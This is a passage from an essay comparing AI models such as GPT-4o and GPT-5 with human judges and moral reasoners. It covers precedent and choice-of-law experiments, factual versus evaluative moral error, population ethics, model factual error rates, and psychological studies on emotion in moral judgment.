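Both precedents were weak, so the results don't show that the model got the law right and the judges got it wrong. One court had mentioned specific direction only in passing, while defining a different basis for guilt. The other had rejected specific direction as a requirement in a case about an officer who helped members of his own army. The real tribunal acquitted a Serbian general in 2013 because specific direction was missing, then rejected the requirement less than a year later. A judge could therefore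 find the precedent unpersuasive without breaking any rule.

The stronger evidence against the judges is that they treated the two defendants differently. A question of law decided the appeal, and its answer can't depend on whether the general is sorry. The 20 judges who upheld the conviction were wrong if the law requires specific direction, and the 12 who acquitted were wrong if it doesn't. If each judge should have followed the precedent in the file, 16 were wrong. So at least 12 of the 32 judges made a legal mistake, unless the law allowed either answer.

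The judges had only 50 minutes to decide a case in an unfamiliar area of law, and one wrote that the outcome "could have been completely different if allowed the typical review time". However, Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a similar but larger experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and again found no precedent effects.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

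The other experiment used a more ordinary case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice could determine whether the damages were capped.

The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. The researchers asked half of the judges to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. They asked the rest to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When both people come from the same state, that state usually has the most significant relationship. Lawyers call Wyoming's approach a rule and South Dakota's a standard, because South Dakota's leaves more to the judge's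 discretion. The researchers also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 for a second paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

The judges weren't necessarily guessing. Guessing between two possible answers would produce a score of about 50%, but so would several consistent habits. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. A judge who always chose the state without the cap would be right in half the Wyoming cases and half the South Dakota cases.

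The summary of *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead. It also reports some bias towards plaintiffs, the people suing. An earlier version of the study, Klerman and Spamann (2021), reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap.

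The judges did not favor the more sympathetic person, however, which makes it harder to explain both experiments by saying that sympathy sways human judges. Sympathy may have mattered in the war-crimes case because the contrast between the two generals was so extreme, or because the law there was less settled.

GPT-5's perfect score covers only eight versions of a single legal problem. Repeating those eight questions hundreds of times would test the model's consistency, but not how it handles other legal problems. The original experiment was also public before GPT-5's release, so the model might have learned from published descriptions which answers the researchers considered correct. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue more generally in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

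### Whether departing from the rule is a fault

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, one that applies legal rules regardless of whether the result seems fair. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on why human judges depart from the rules.

On one view, judges depart from the law because irrelevant things influence them. A defendant's charm or contrition after the war has no bearing on whether he committed a crime during it, and a judge who responds to them is biased in the same way as one who responds to his skin color. If so, a model that ignores them is more reliable, at least in this respect.

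On the other view, experienced judges can sense when a rule would produce an injustice that its drafters didn't foresee, and they bend it. Posner argued for this view in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Since law students also apply the law rigidly, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but that may be because students lack other things judges have, such as practice in running a trial and in noticing when a witness is lying. The comparison therefore leaves open whether losing that rigidity with experience makes someone a better or worse judge.

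The war-crimes verdicts don't fit well with the more flattering view of judges. If it is unjust to convict a general for supplying an ally, it is unjust to convict Vuković as well as Horvat. Remorse could reasonably affect each man's sentence, but the judges were deciding only guilt. The two men also differed in nationality, so the experiment can't rule out that some judges were harsher on Vuković because he was a Serb.

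The car accident better illustrates how a sense of justice might influence a judge. A passenger's injuries are equally painful on either side of a state line, so a judge might think it unfair to cap her compensation because of where the accident happened. This could explain the awards of full compensation, but not why judges applied Wyoming's approach in South Dakota, which looks more like habit or error.

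The judges' written reasons don't show whether the defendants' characteristics influenced their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn report that the reasons did not mention those characteristics and discussed law and policy instead, although one judge, upholding Horvat's conviction, did dismiss "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Judges who were swayed may not have realized it, or may have left it out because they knew it was improper.

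This may also help explain why the models are so formalist. Posner points out that they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If sympathy influences verdicts but rarely shows up in the opinions, a model trained on them will learn to judge more formally than judges do. Human writing usually passes human biases on to models, but here it may filter one out, along with any good judgment that the sympathy reflected.

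### Separating sympathy from a sense of injustice

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying injustice and likeability separately. Suppose the law says that people must file an appeal within 30 days, and a man files his a day late. In some versions, the court had told him the wrong date, and in others he forgot. He is polite and sorry in some versions and rude in others. The law requires the judge to reject the appeal in every version.

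| Why he was late | His manner | Judge swayed by liking | Judge who corrects injustice | Strict formalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court's mistake | Polite | Allows the appeal | Allows it | Rejects it |
| The court's mistake | Rude | Rejects it | Allows it | Rejects it |
| He forgot | Polite | Allows it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| He forgot | Rude | Rejects it | Rejects it | Rejects it |

The two middle rows distinguish a judge who is swayed by liking from one who corrects injustice. Real judges would probably do some of both, and with enough judges and cases, researchers could estimate how strong each tendency is. The researchers would need a separate panel to decide beforehand which outcomes are unjust. The test would therefore still rely on human moral judgment, but it could use cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

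The researchers should also ask every participant, human or machine, how the law requires the judge to rule and whether that ruling would be just. A model that rejects the appeal but calls the result unfair has identified the injustice and followed its instructions anyway. The verdicts alone don't show whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 did this or failed to recognize the injustice.

The closest study is Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, it compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where legal rules conflicted with justice. The people balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider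 sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

These results suggest that the models' formalism comes partly from the instructions. They also reveal a different weakness. A judge should sometimes follow a slightly unfair rule but reject a grossly unfair one, and a judge who can only follow all unfair rules or reject them all will get some of those cases wrong.

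Models are less formalist in other legal tasks. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, found that models deciding whether someone acted reasonably weigh social cues much as people do. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models playing jurors responded to defendants' emotional statements and to what the jurors had in common with the defendant. The researchers had given these jurors detailed personal profiles, so the models may have been predicting how such people would vote. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that models voted guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models still shared some human biases, including one against white defendants.

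### Why legal correctness is not moral correctness

GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a rule reliably, but not whether it can tell when a rule is monstrous. In the 1850s, for example, the Fugitive Slave Act required American officials to send people who had escaped slavery back to their owners. A model that applied the act without error would have scored 100% on a test of legal correctness while taking part in a terrible wrong, and an official who found excuses to let people go would have scored badly.

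But judges also have moral reasons to follow the law. People plan their lives around published rules, elected legislatures write many of those rules, and a judge who bends a rule for good reasons makes it easier for another judge to bend it for bad ones. A judge may therefore have a moral duty to reach a result that she would not have chosen as a legislator. Whether a result is just and whether a judge should impose it are separate moral questions, and someone could answer one well and the other poorly.

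The law also doesn't always supply an answer. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), describe three kinds of case that force judges to rely on contested values. The situation may be new, the legal standard may be too imprecise to settle whether the facts meet it, or the case may involve values that can't be compared on a common scale. The dispute over specific direction arguably involved an imprecise standard.

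Some of these experiments lack the known correct answers that made court cases attractive to researchers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', whose disagreements resembled those in the older sentencing studies. To estimate accuracy, the researchers had to use the judges' own average sentence as the benchmark, which hides any bias the judges share.

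## Evidence on how much moral error is factual

Factual errors are wrong moral verdicts that result from false or missing beliefs about non-moral facts, such as how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Evaluative errors are wrong verdicts that would remain even if the judge knew all of those facts. An AI that knows more than people do can correct factual errors directly, but knowledge alone won't correct evaluative ones. The case for a machine judge is therefore stronger if most human moral error is factual.

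### Beliefs and attitudes

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew a similar distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944). People disagree in belief when they can't both be right about the facts, and in attitude when they can't both get what they want. Two doctors who give different explanations for a fever disagree in belief. A couple who can't agree whether to spend Saturday at the opera or the football disagree in attitude, even if they know exactly what each would be like. Stevenson thought that moral disputes always involve attitudes and usually involve beliefs too. Evidence can be relied on to end such a dispute only if the clash of attitudes depends on the disagreement in belief. (Whether the attitudes that remain could be mistaken depends on what moral truth is.)

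Evidence ended one dispute about how babies should sleep. For much of the 20th century, many experts told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that a baby on its back would choke. A grandmother could sincerely think her daughter irresponsible for doing otherwise, though both wanted the baby to live. Researchers then established that sleeping on the front made sudden infant death more likely, and around 1990 the official advice changed. In 2005, Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a systematic review of the evidence available by 1970 would have revealed the danger, and might have prevented over 10,000 infant deaths in the UK. People could have recognized the danger without better values by finding and combining the existing studies, which a machine could plausibly do better than people.

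### Ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list ignorance, confusion and bias as human failings. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He had no time to read the patients' charts, he was groggy, and he presumably liked some patients more than others. Only the first of these problems is a simple lack of facts. A confused judge has the facts but can't put them together, and a biased one gives weight to something that shouldn't count.

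Their method tries to predict what people would decide without these faults. Researchers ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and shouldn't influence who gets a kidney, tidy up the list, and check it with new participants. They then present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, much like the cases that Dickerson and colleagues later gave to language models. A machine-learning system learns to predict each person's choices, and the researchers correct its predictions for each kind of error:

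- For ignorance, they give participants different amounts of information and measure how far their choices change.
- For confusion, they vary the number of features. If someone gives a feature great weight when patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the extra detail may have confused her.
- For bias, they hide features such as race and wealth, then check whether the predictions still favor one group, since a postal code can reveal both.

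A surgeon who disagreed with the corrected prediction would have a reason to stop and think. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these corrections when they published the method in 2021.

The method can remove factual errors and biases that people would disown, but not a mistaken value that they would keep. Most participants in an early survey said that past drinking should affect who gets a kidney. If they would still say so when well informed and clear-headed, the corrected system will count drinking against patients, whether or not that is fair. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept this limit and say they don't aim to build a machine that tells people what is really moral.

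### Changing the facts to see whether the verdict follows

The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb tested how far moral verdicts depend on factual beliefs by asking children and students to suppose the opposite of what they believed. People who accept spanking, for example, often believe that it teaches children to behave. Many participants changed their verdicts when they supposed that such beliefs were false. Supposing something during an interview is easier than coming to believe it, so real evidence might change fewer verdicts.

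The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a dispute between psychologists over whether an apparent disagreement about values was really about facts. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, considered it a serious wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly, or for an eldest son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with either. Elliot Turiel and colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about the consequences. The Hindus believed that the chicken would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation, and that fish could stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. An American who believed this might well condemn the same acts. Even disputes about non-moral facts may be hard for an AI to settle, though, because it can't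 check claims such as what happens to a soul after death.

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2025) found in *Moral Disagreement via a Universal Harm-Based Mind* that American liberals and conservatives differ in who or what they assume is vulnerable to harm, and that changing these assumptions can change moral judgments.

Some moral verdicts do not depend on beliefs about harm. When Turiel, Wainryb and a colleague interviewed American students in 1991, many who condemned pornography said it caused harm, but those who condemned incest typically appealed to custom, religion or what is natural. More recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues found that people condemned some acts they described as harmless. New information about harm would presumably not change those verdicts.

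### Predicting who will come back to court

The best-known estimate of what better factual judgment could achieve comes from bail decisions. American judges decide whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, largely by predicting whether he will come back to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City records to make the same prediction.

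Comparing the algorithm with judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Some judges are more lenient than others, although they see similar defendants, so the researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released. They let the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to jail, until it was jailing as large a share of defendants as a stricter judge. They could then compare its results with the stricter judge's.

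The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* gives the main estimates from the 2017 working paper:

| How the court uses the predictions | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Jail as many people as now | 24.7% fewer failures to appear and 11.1% less crime of other kinds |
| Allow as many failures to appear as now | 42.0% fewer people in jail before trial |

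According to the working paper's abstract, the court could achieve such gains while jailing a smaller percentage of Black and Hispanic people. The abstract also reports that judges seem to treat some things about a defendant as predictive of his behavior when they aren't.

For every 1,000 people in jail awaiting trial, a court with better predictions could hold 580 and see no more missed court dates. This result comes from a simulation, but it suggests that judges make a lot of factual errors. Judges may also have trouble learning from experience because, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?* points out, a judge can find out that she was wrong to release someone, but never that she was wrong to detain him. This could make judges harsher.

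However, the study assumed that the purpose of detention is to prevent missed court dates or crime, and measured how well judges and the algorithm served that purpose. The two rows of the table use the same predictions, so choosing between them requires a judgment about how many people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one missed court date. If judges now set that number too high, an algorithm that copies their detention rate will remove the factual error but keep the evaluative one.

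Machines don't always predict better than people. American courts have used a commercial risk tool called COMPAS to assess more than a million defendants, but according to *Psychological AI*, it predicts reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Disagreement among people who share the facts

The philosopher Richard Boyd claimed in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would eliminate almost all ordinary moral disagreement. If he was right, a well-informed machine could do most of what a good moral judge does. Richard Brandt had already looked for counterexamples in the 1940s and 1950s by living among and interviewing Hopi people in the American Southwest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he found that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them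 so roughly that they seldom lived long. One of his informants said that nobody objected.

Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this. His informants didn't think that birds feel no pain, or that animals are rewarded in the afterlife for their suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a basic difference of attitude.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) took up Brandt's project. They use the term "defusing explanations" for attempts to show that a moral disagreement comes from ignorance, irrationality or self-interest, and they looked for disagreements that such explanations can't account for. One of their examples comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with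 his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Southern employers responded more sympathetically to the killer than northern ones did, but employers in both regions treated the thief alike. Doris and Plakias attribute this to a culture of honor in the South, and find it hard to imagine a fact that would remove the difference.

*Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes another example, an unpublished experiment in which American and Chinese students read about officials who frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to say the officials did wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say they did right. Yet the two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riot would have caused suffering.

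A realist can reply that the researchers missed some factual differences. The students might have disagreed about whether the truth would come out, or whether people would trust the courts afterwards. Southern employers might believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon face worse. Researchers have overlooked such beliefs before. Shaun Nichols treated spitting into your own glass at a dinner party as disgusting but harmless. When Edward Royzman and colleagues asked people about the same story, 71% said the other guests were negatively affected.

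This reply weakens as researchers ask more factual questions without finding a difference, though they can never ask them all. It is also less convincing about the birds, because Brandt searched specifically for a factual explanation. Fitzpatrick defends realism differently, arguing that most moral judgments are quick intuitions and that people who haven't tried to fit theirs into a coherent whole might agree more if they did. If so, they need help with reflection as well as more facts.

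Nobody has a credible estimate of what share of moral disagreement would remain if everyone had full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls confident estimates premature, partly because philosophers haven't agreed on what counts as a shortcoming in a moral judge. For example, some think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it can help.

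### When the verdict comes first

People's moral views match their factual beliefs very closely, but the match is a poor measure of how much moral error comes from factual error, because people often fit their factual beliefs to their moral views. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that people adjust their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of whether the act is wrong in itself.

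In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe evidence from more than 1,500 people who answered questions about the death penalty, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and more drawbacks they expected from it. Even in the footbridge dilemma, people who thought it wrong to push the large man also thought that doing so was less likely to stop the trolley.

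These people might have based their moral views on the consequences they expected. To test this, Liu and Ditto had participants read an essay that defended or attacked the death penalty on moral grounds, without mentioning its effects. The essays changed both the participants' moral views and their factual beliefs. Those who read that the death penalty is wrong became more inclined to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime.

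Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that the tendency is strongest in people who have firm moral convictions and think they are well informed. Some people may not see it as a fault. In three studies, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* found that people treat moral considerations as good reasons to believe things the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime.

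Surveys exaggerate how many moral verdicts a well-informed machine could correct, because some people hold false factual beliefs as a result of their verdicts. If a woman wrongly believes that the death penalty never deters anyone because she opposes it, correcting her will probably leave her verdict unchanged. Experiments that change the facts, as Wainryb's did, are a better guide. The Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall thought that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this the Marshall Hypothesis and cite a 1976 study as confirming it. Still, someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die has little reason to change her mind when she learns that executions don't deter.

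Some moral words make it harder to tell factual error from evaluative error. Someone who calls a farmer cruel is saying that he causes suffering in a certain way and also condemning him for it. Philosophers call such words "thick". If one person says that keeping hens in cages is cruel and another denies it, they may disagree about how much the hens suffer, about whether that much suffering is acceptable, or about both. Asking them both to describe the cage without the word "cruel" might separate the factual question from the evaluative one, but some philosophers doubt that this is always possible.

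### Whether adding happy lives makes a world better

Population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has disputes that no further information could settle. Suppose World A contains a billion people, each with a welfare of 80 on a scale where any life above zero is worth living. World B contains the same people, just as well off, plus another billion who each have a welfare of 20 and are glad to be alive.

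| What matters | World A | World B | Verdict on World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 billion | 100 billion | Better |
| Average welfare | 80 | 50 | Worse |
| Welfare of those who exist in both worlds | 80 each | 80 each | Neither better nor worse |

The example stipulates all the facts about both worlds, so everyone in this dispute can know them. An AI that knew more about psychology or economics would have no advantage.

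Advanced AI could still help by showing what each view implies. If only total welfare matters, a world of 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 is better than World A. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. If only average welfare matters and everyone alive has a welfare of −80, creating more people with a welfare of −50 is an improvement, even though their lives would be miserable.

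The third view also has a problem if it means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. World A plus one person with a welfare of 20 would then be exactly as good as World A, and so would World A plus the same person with a welfare of 40. The two larger worlds would therefore be equally good, even though the added person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. Someone who held this view without noticing the problem was confused, and a machine could point it out. But they could respond by giving up the view or by saying that some worlds aren't precisely comparable, and choosing between these responses takes evaluative judgment.

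### Models get facts wrong too

A machine can only correct people's factual errors if its own beliefs are more accurate. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with a single correct answer:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The questions were deliberately hard, the models couldn't search the web, and stronger models have appeared since, so these are not the error rates of the best systems in late 2026. But the comparison shows why an adviser shouldn't be judged on accuracy alone. o4-mini got slightly more answers right but nearly three times as many wrong, because it almost never declined to answer. A surgeon choosing between two patients would be better off hearing that a survival rate is unknown than a confident guess.

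Models may also have learned factual beliefs that people had adjusted to fit their moral views. If opponents of the death penalty mostly write that it doesn't deter crime and supporters mostly write that it does, a model trained on both could learn to describe the evidence in whatever way fits the moral position in the conversation. Researchers could test for this by repeating Liu and Ditto's experiment on a model, giving it an essay that makes only moral arguments about the death penalty and then asking it about deterrence.

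## Clinical and psychological evidence on judgment without emotion

Knowing more facts won't make a machine a good moral judge if moral judgment also needs feelings that the machine lacks. David Hume argued in the 18th century that people can find the wrongness of a murder only by noticing their own disapproval, not by examining the facts of the case. Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgment depends on feeling. Jesse Prinz, a present-day sentimentalist, thinks that to believe stealing is wrong is to be disposed to feel anger at thieves and guilt about your own thefts. Shaun Nichols gives feeling a smaller role. He thinks people learn rules against harming others, and their emotional response to suffering makes those rules seem especially serious.

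Rationalists, most famously Kant, hold that reason alone can produce moral judgments. They can accept that people usually feel something when they judge, because the feeling might follow the judgment or might only motivate people to act on it.

Even if sentimentalists are right, a machine without feelings might still give accurate verdicts. A color-blind driver can learn that the top traffic light means stop, and a machine could learn which acts make people angry or guilty. But the driver would make mistakes at a junction where the lights were in a different order. Psychologists have looked for similar mistakes in people with impaired emotions.

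### Hitting people and talking in class

Psychopaths are an obvious group to study, since a lack of empathy and guilt is central to the diagnosis. Many researchers have tested whether they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Children as young as three make this distinction, saying that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it but that hitting someone would still be wrong.

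In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths held in a treatment facility distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Sackris reports in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that six of them did not. They tended to treat breaches of convention as wrong regardless of what anyone in authority said, whereas Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release.

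In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to identify which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were wrong in this sense, so that nobody could look virtuous by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of the score did, and so did IQ.

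Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that Blair asked prisoners what they thought was wrong, whereas the new instructions from Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can say which foods a village considers sinful without believing that any of them are. Levy also points out that prisoners with more of the emotional symptoms of psychopathy did worse, as a sentimentalist would expect.

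This objection bears strongly on whether psychopaths have moral beliefs, but less on reliability, since even a mimic like Delphi can be about as reliable as the people it copies.

Sackris says that every attempt to replicate Blair's finding has failed, while Levy says the replications partly support it. The overall effect seems to be small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing people and at 0.10 with unusual scores on tests of moral reasoning, so it accounts for about 2.6% and 1% of the variation between people, respectively.

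A small average effect could hide a larger one in some kinds of cases. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. It found that psychopathy affected people's judgments about frightening others.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults. This region at the front of the brain helps produce social emotions. The six had largely normal intelligence and still knew the usual moral rules, but showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

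Each participant answered questions about 50 scenarios. The six patients answered normally in the 18 that did not involve morality and the 11 that involved indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person. They also answered normally in eight of the 21 scenarios about direct harm. In one of those eight, a parent considers abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all six patients rejected the idea.

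The patients differed from the others in the remaining 13 scenarios, such as one about smothering your baby to save other people. Their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. For example, if a healthy person said yes to 20% of these questions, a patient would say yes to about 54%. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, including one to save as many people as possible, without the horror that usually stops people from applying it.

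Six patients is a tiny sample, but they said yes more often than both comparison groups in every one of the 13 scenarios. So feeling probably influences verdicts in some very hard cases, though not necessarily for the better. A strict utilitarian would say that you ought to smother the baby, and that the brain damage had made these patients better judges of such cases.

There is clearer evidence that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex causes mistakes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, reports that patients with this damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions. If a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee believing it is poison, someone who looks only at the outcome will see little wrong with what she did. Few people would agree, whatever their moral views.

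Stronger feelings don't reliably produce better verdicts either. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients became more emotionally aroused than healthy people when considering moral dilemmas, and were less willing to harm one person to save others. A utilitarian would call this a distortion, while someone who thinks such harm is always wrong would call it an improvement.

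### Whether it is acceptable and whether you would do it

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were more willing to cause indirect harm than direct harm, and their responses did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that normal social emotions aren't necessary for this kind of moral judgment.

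The study was too small to establish this. In four of the 11 dilemmas about directly harming someone for the benefit of others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men. In a group of 14, differences of that size could be real or due to chance. The researchers also counted anyone who scored at least 26 out of 40 on the standard checklist as a psychopath, although the usual threshold is 30. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of 60 people, suggests another reason such comparisons show no difference. Different components of psychopathy had opposite relationships with people's answers, so these relationships did not show up in the total score.

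Both Cima and Koenigs asked participants "Would you...?", so a person who thought it right to smother the baby might still say no because she couldn't bring herself to do it. To separate judgment from choice, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* asked 102 students both whether each act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially a lack of feeling, were more willing to sacrifice someone but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable.

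This result fits Cima's slogan better than Cima's own experiment does. If it holds for people with clinical psychopathy, not just students, missing emotions may mainly affect what people are prepared to do rather than what they judge to be right. The result also means we can't tell from the question Koenigs asked whether the six patients had unusual moral opinions or were just unusually willing to act on ordinary ones.

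### Sharing a feeling, recognizing it and caring about it

Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things. A nurse whose patient is terrified of an operation might come to share his fear. She might work out that he is afraid, and what he fears, without feeling any fear herself. Or she might care about him and want him to feel better. A good con artist recognizes what his victims feel but doesn't care about them, while a devoted but clumsy friend may care a great deal and still misread everything.

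These differences matter for the best-known argument from autism. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett pointed out that researchers had described both psychopaths and autistic people as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people are highly conscientious and try hard to treat others fairly. If they can be moral without empathy, she argued, then a lack of empathy doesn't explain psychopaths' moral failings. She thought a Kantian account fits better, on which moral concern comes from taking reasons seriously.

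Critics replied to Kennett that autistic people and psychopaths have difficulty with different kinds of empathy. Autistic people may have trouble recognizing what someone feels (non-autistic people also have trouble reading autistic people), but they are often very upset to learn that someone is suffering. Psychopaths can be good at reading people and not care. Kennett's argument therefore counts against the claim that a moral person must be quick to sense what others feel. It doesn't show that moral concern can survive without any feeling, because the people in her examples do care about others.

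Sharing people's feelings may even make someone a worse moral judge. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel works like a spotlight on whoever is close, familiar or easy to picture. Prinz adds that people empathize more with those who are attractive or similar to themselves. In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995, people heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. About three quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt moved her ahead of children with stronger claims, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective. Other experiments found that people gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the group needed the same amount of money.

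A judge that doesn't share the feelings of the person in front of it has an advantage when sympathy would sway the verdict, as can happen in court. But neither Bloom nor Prinz recommends a judge with no emotions. Bloom wants people to keep caring about others and to use reasoning to decide how best to help. Prinz remains a sentimentalist, and thinks that anger and guilt play the role in morality that people attribute to empathy. People can be angry about tax evasion, for instance, without imagining the feelings of any particular victim. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* found that people who care less about others give more utilitarian answers, which is some evidence that caring influences verdicts too.

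### What carries over from patients to machines

All of these patients still had some emotions. Koenigs and colleagues note that people with ventromedial damage can be irritable and quick to anger, and psychopaths get angry too. The patients also grew up among people who praised them, scolded them and explained how they had hurt somebody. They may have needed working emotions to learn from this, even if they could later make moral judgments without them.

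A 1999 study by Steven Anderson and colleagues supports this possibility. It described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions and seemed never to have properly learned the rules. With only two cases, it is hard to be sure that missing emotions were the reason.

A language model has had no childhood, but it learns from text written by people who had one. If guilt helped a writer see that she had treated her sister badly, the model can learn her conclusion from the text without feeling guilty. Evidence that people need emotions to learn morality therefore doesn't show that models do. The patients' mostly normal verdicts also don't show that a learner without any emotions would judge well. Models' success on everyday cases is more direct evidence that such a learner would, but that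 evidence is limited, as already described, because researchers mostly scored the models' verdicts against human ones.

Learning secondhand has its own dangers. If people write more movingly about one lost child than about a famine, a model could learn to favor the single victim without feeling anything for her. People's discomfort also sometimes alerts them to a new kind of wrong before anyone has written a good argument against it. A model that depends on what people have already written might notice such wrongs later than they do. (Whether a being that can't suffer could really understand what is bad about suffering is a separate, philosophical question.)

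### Emotion-like representations in language models

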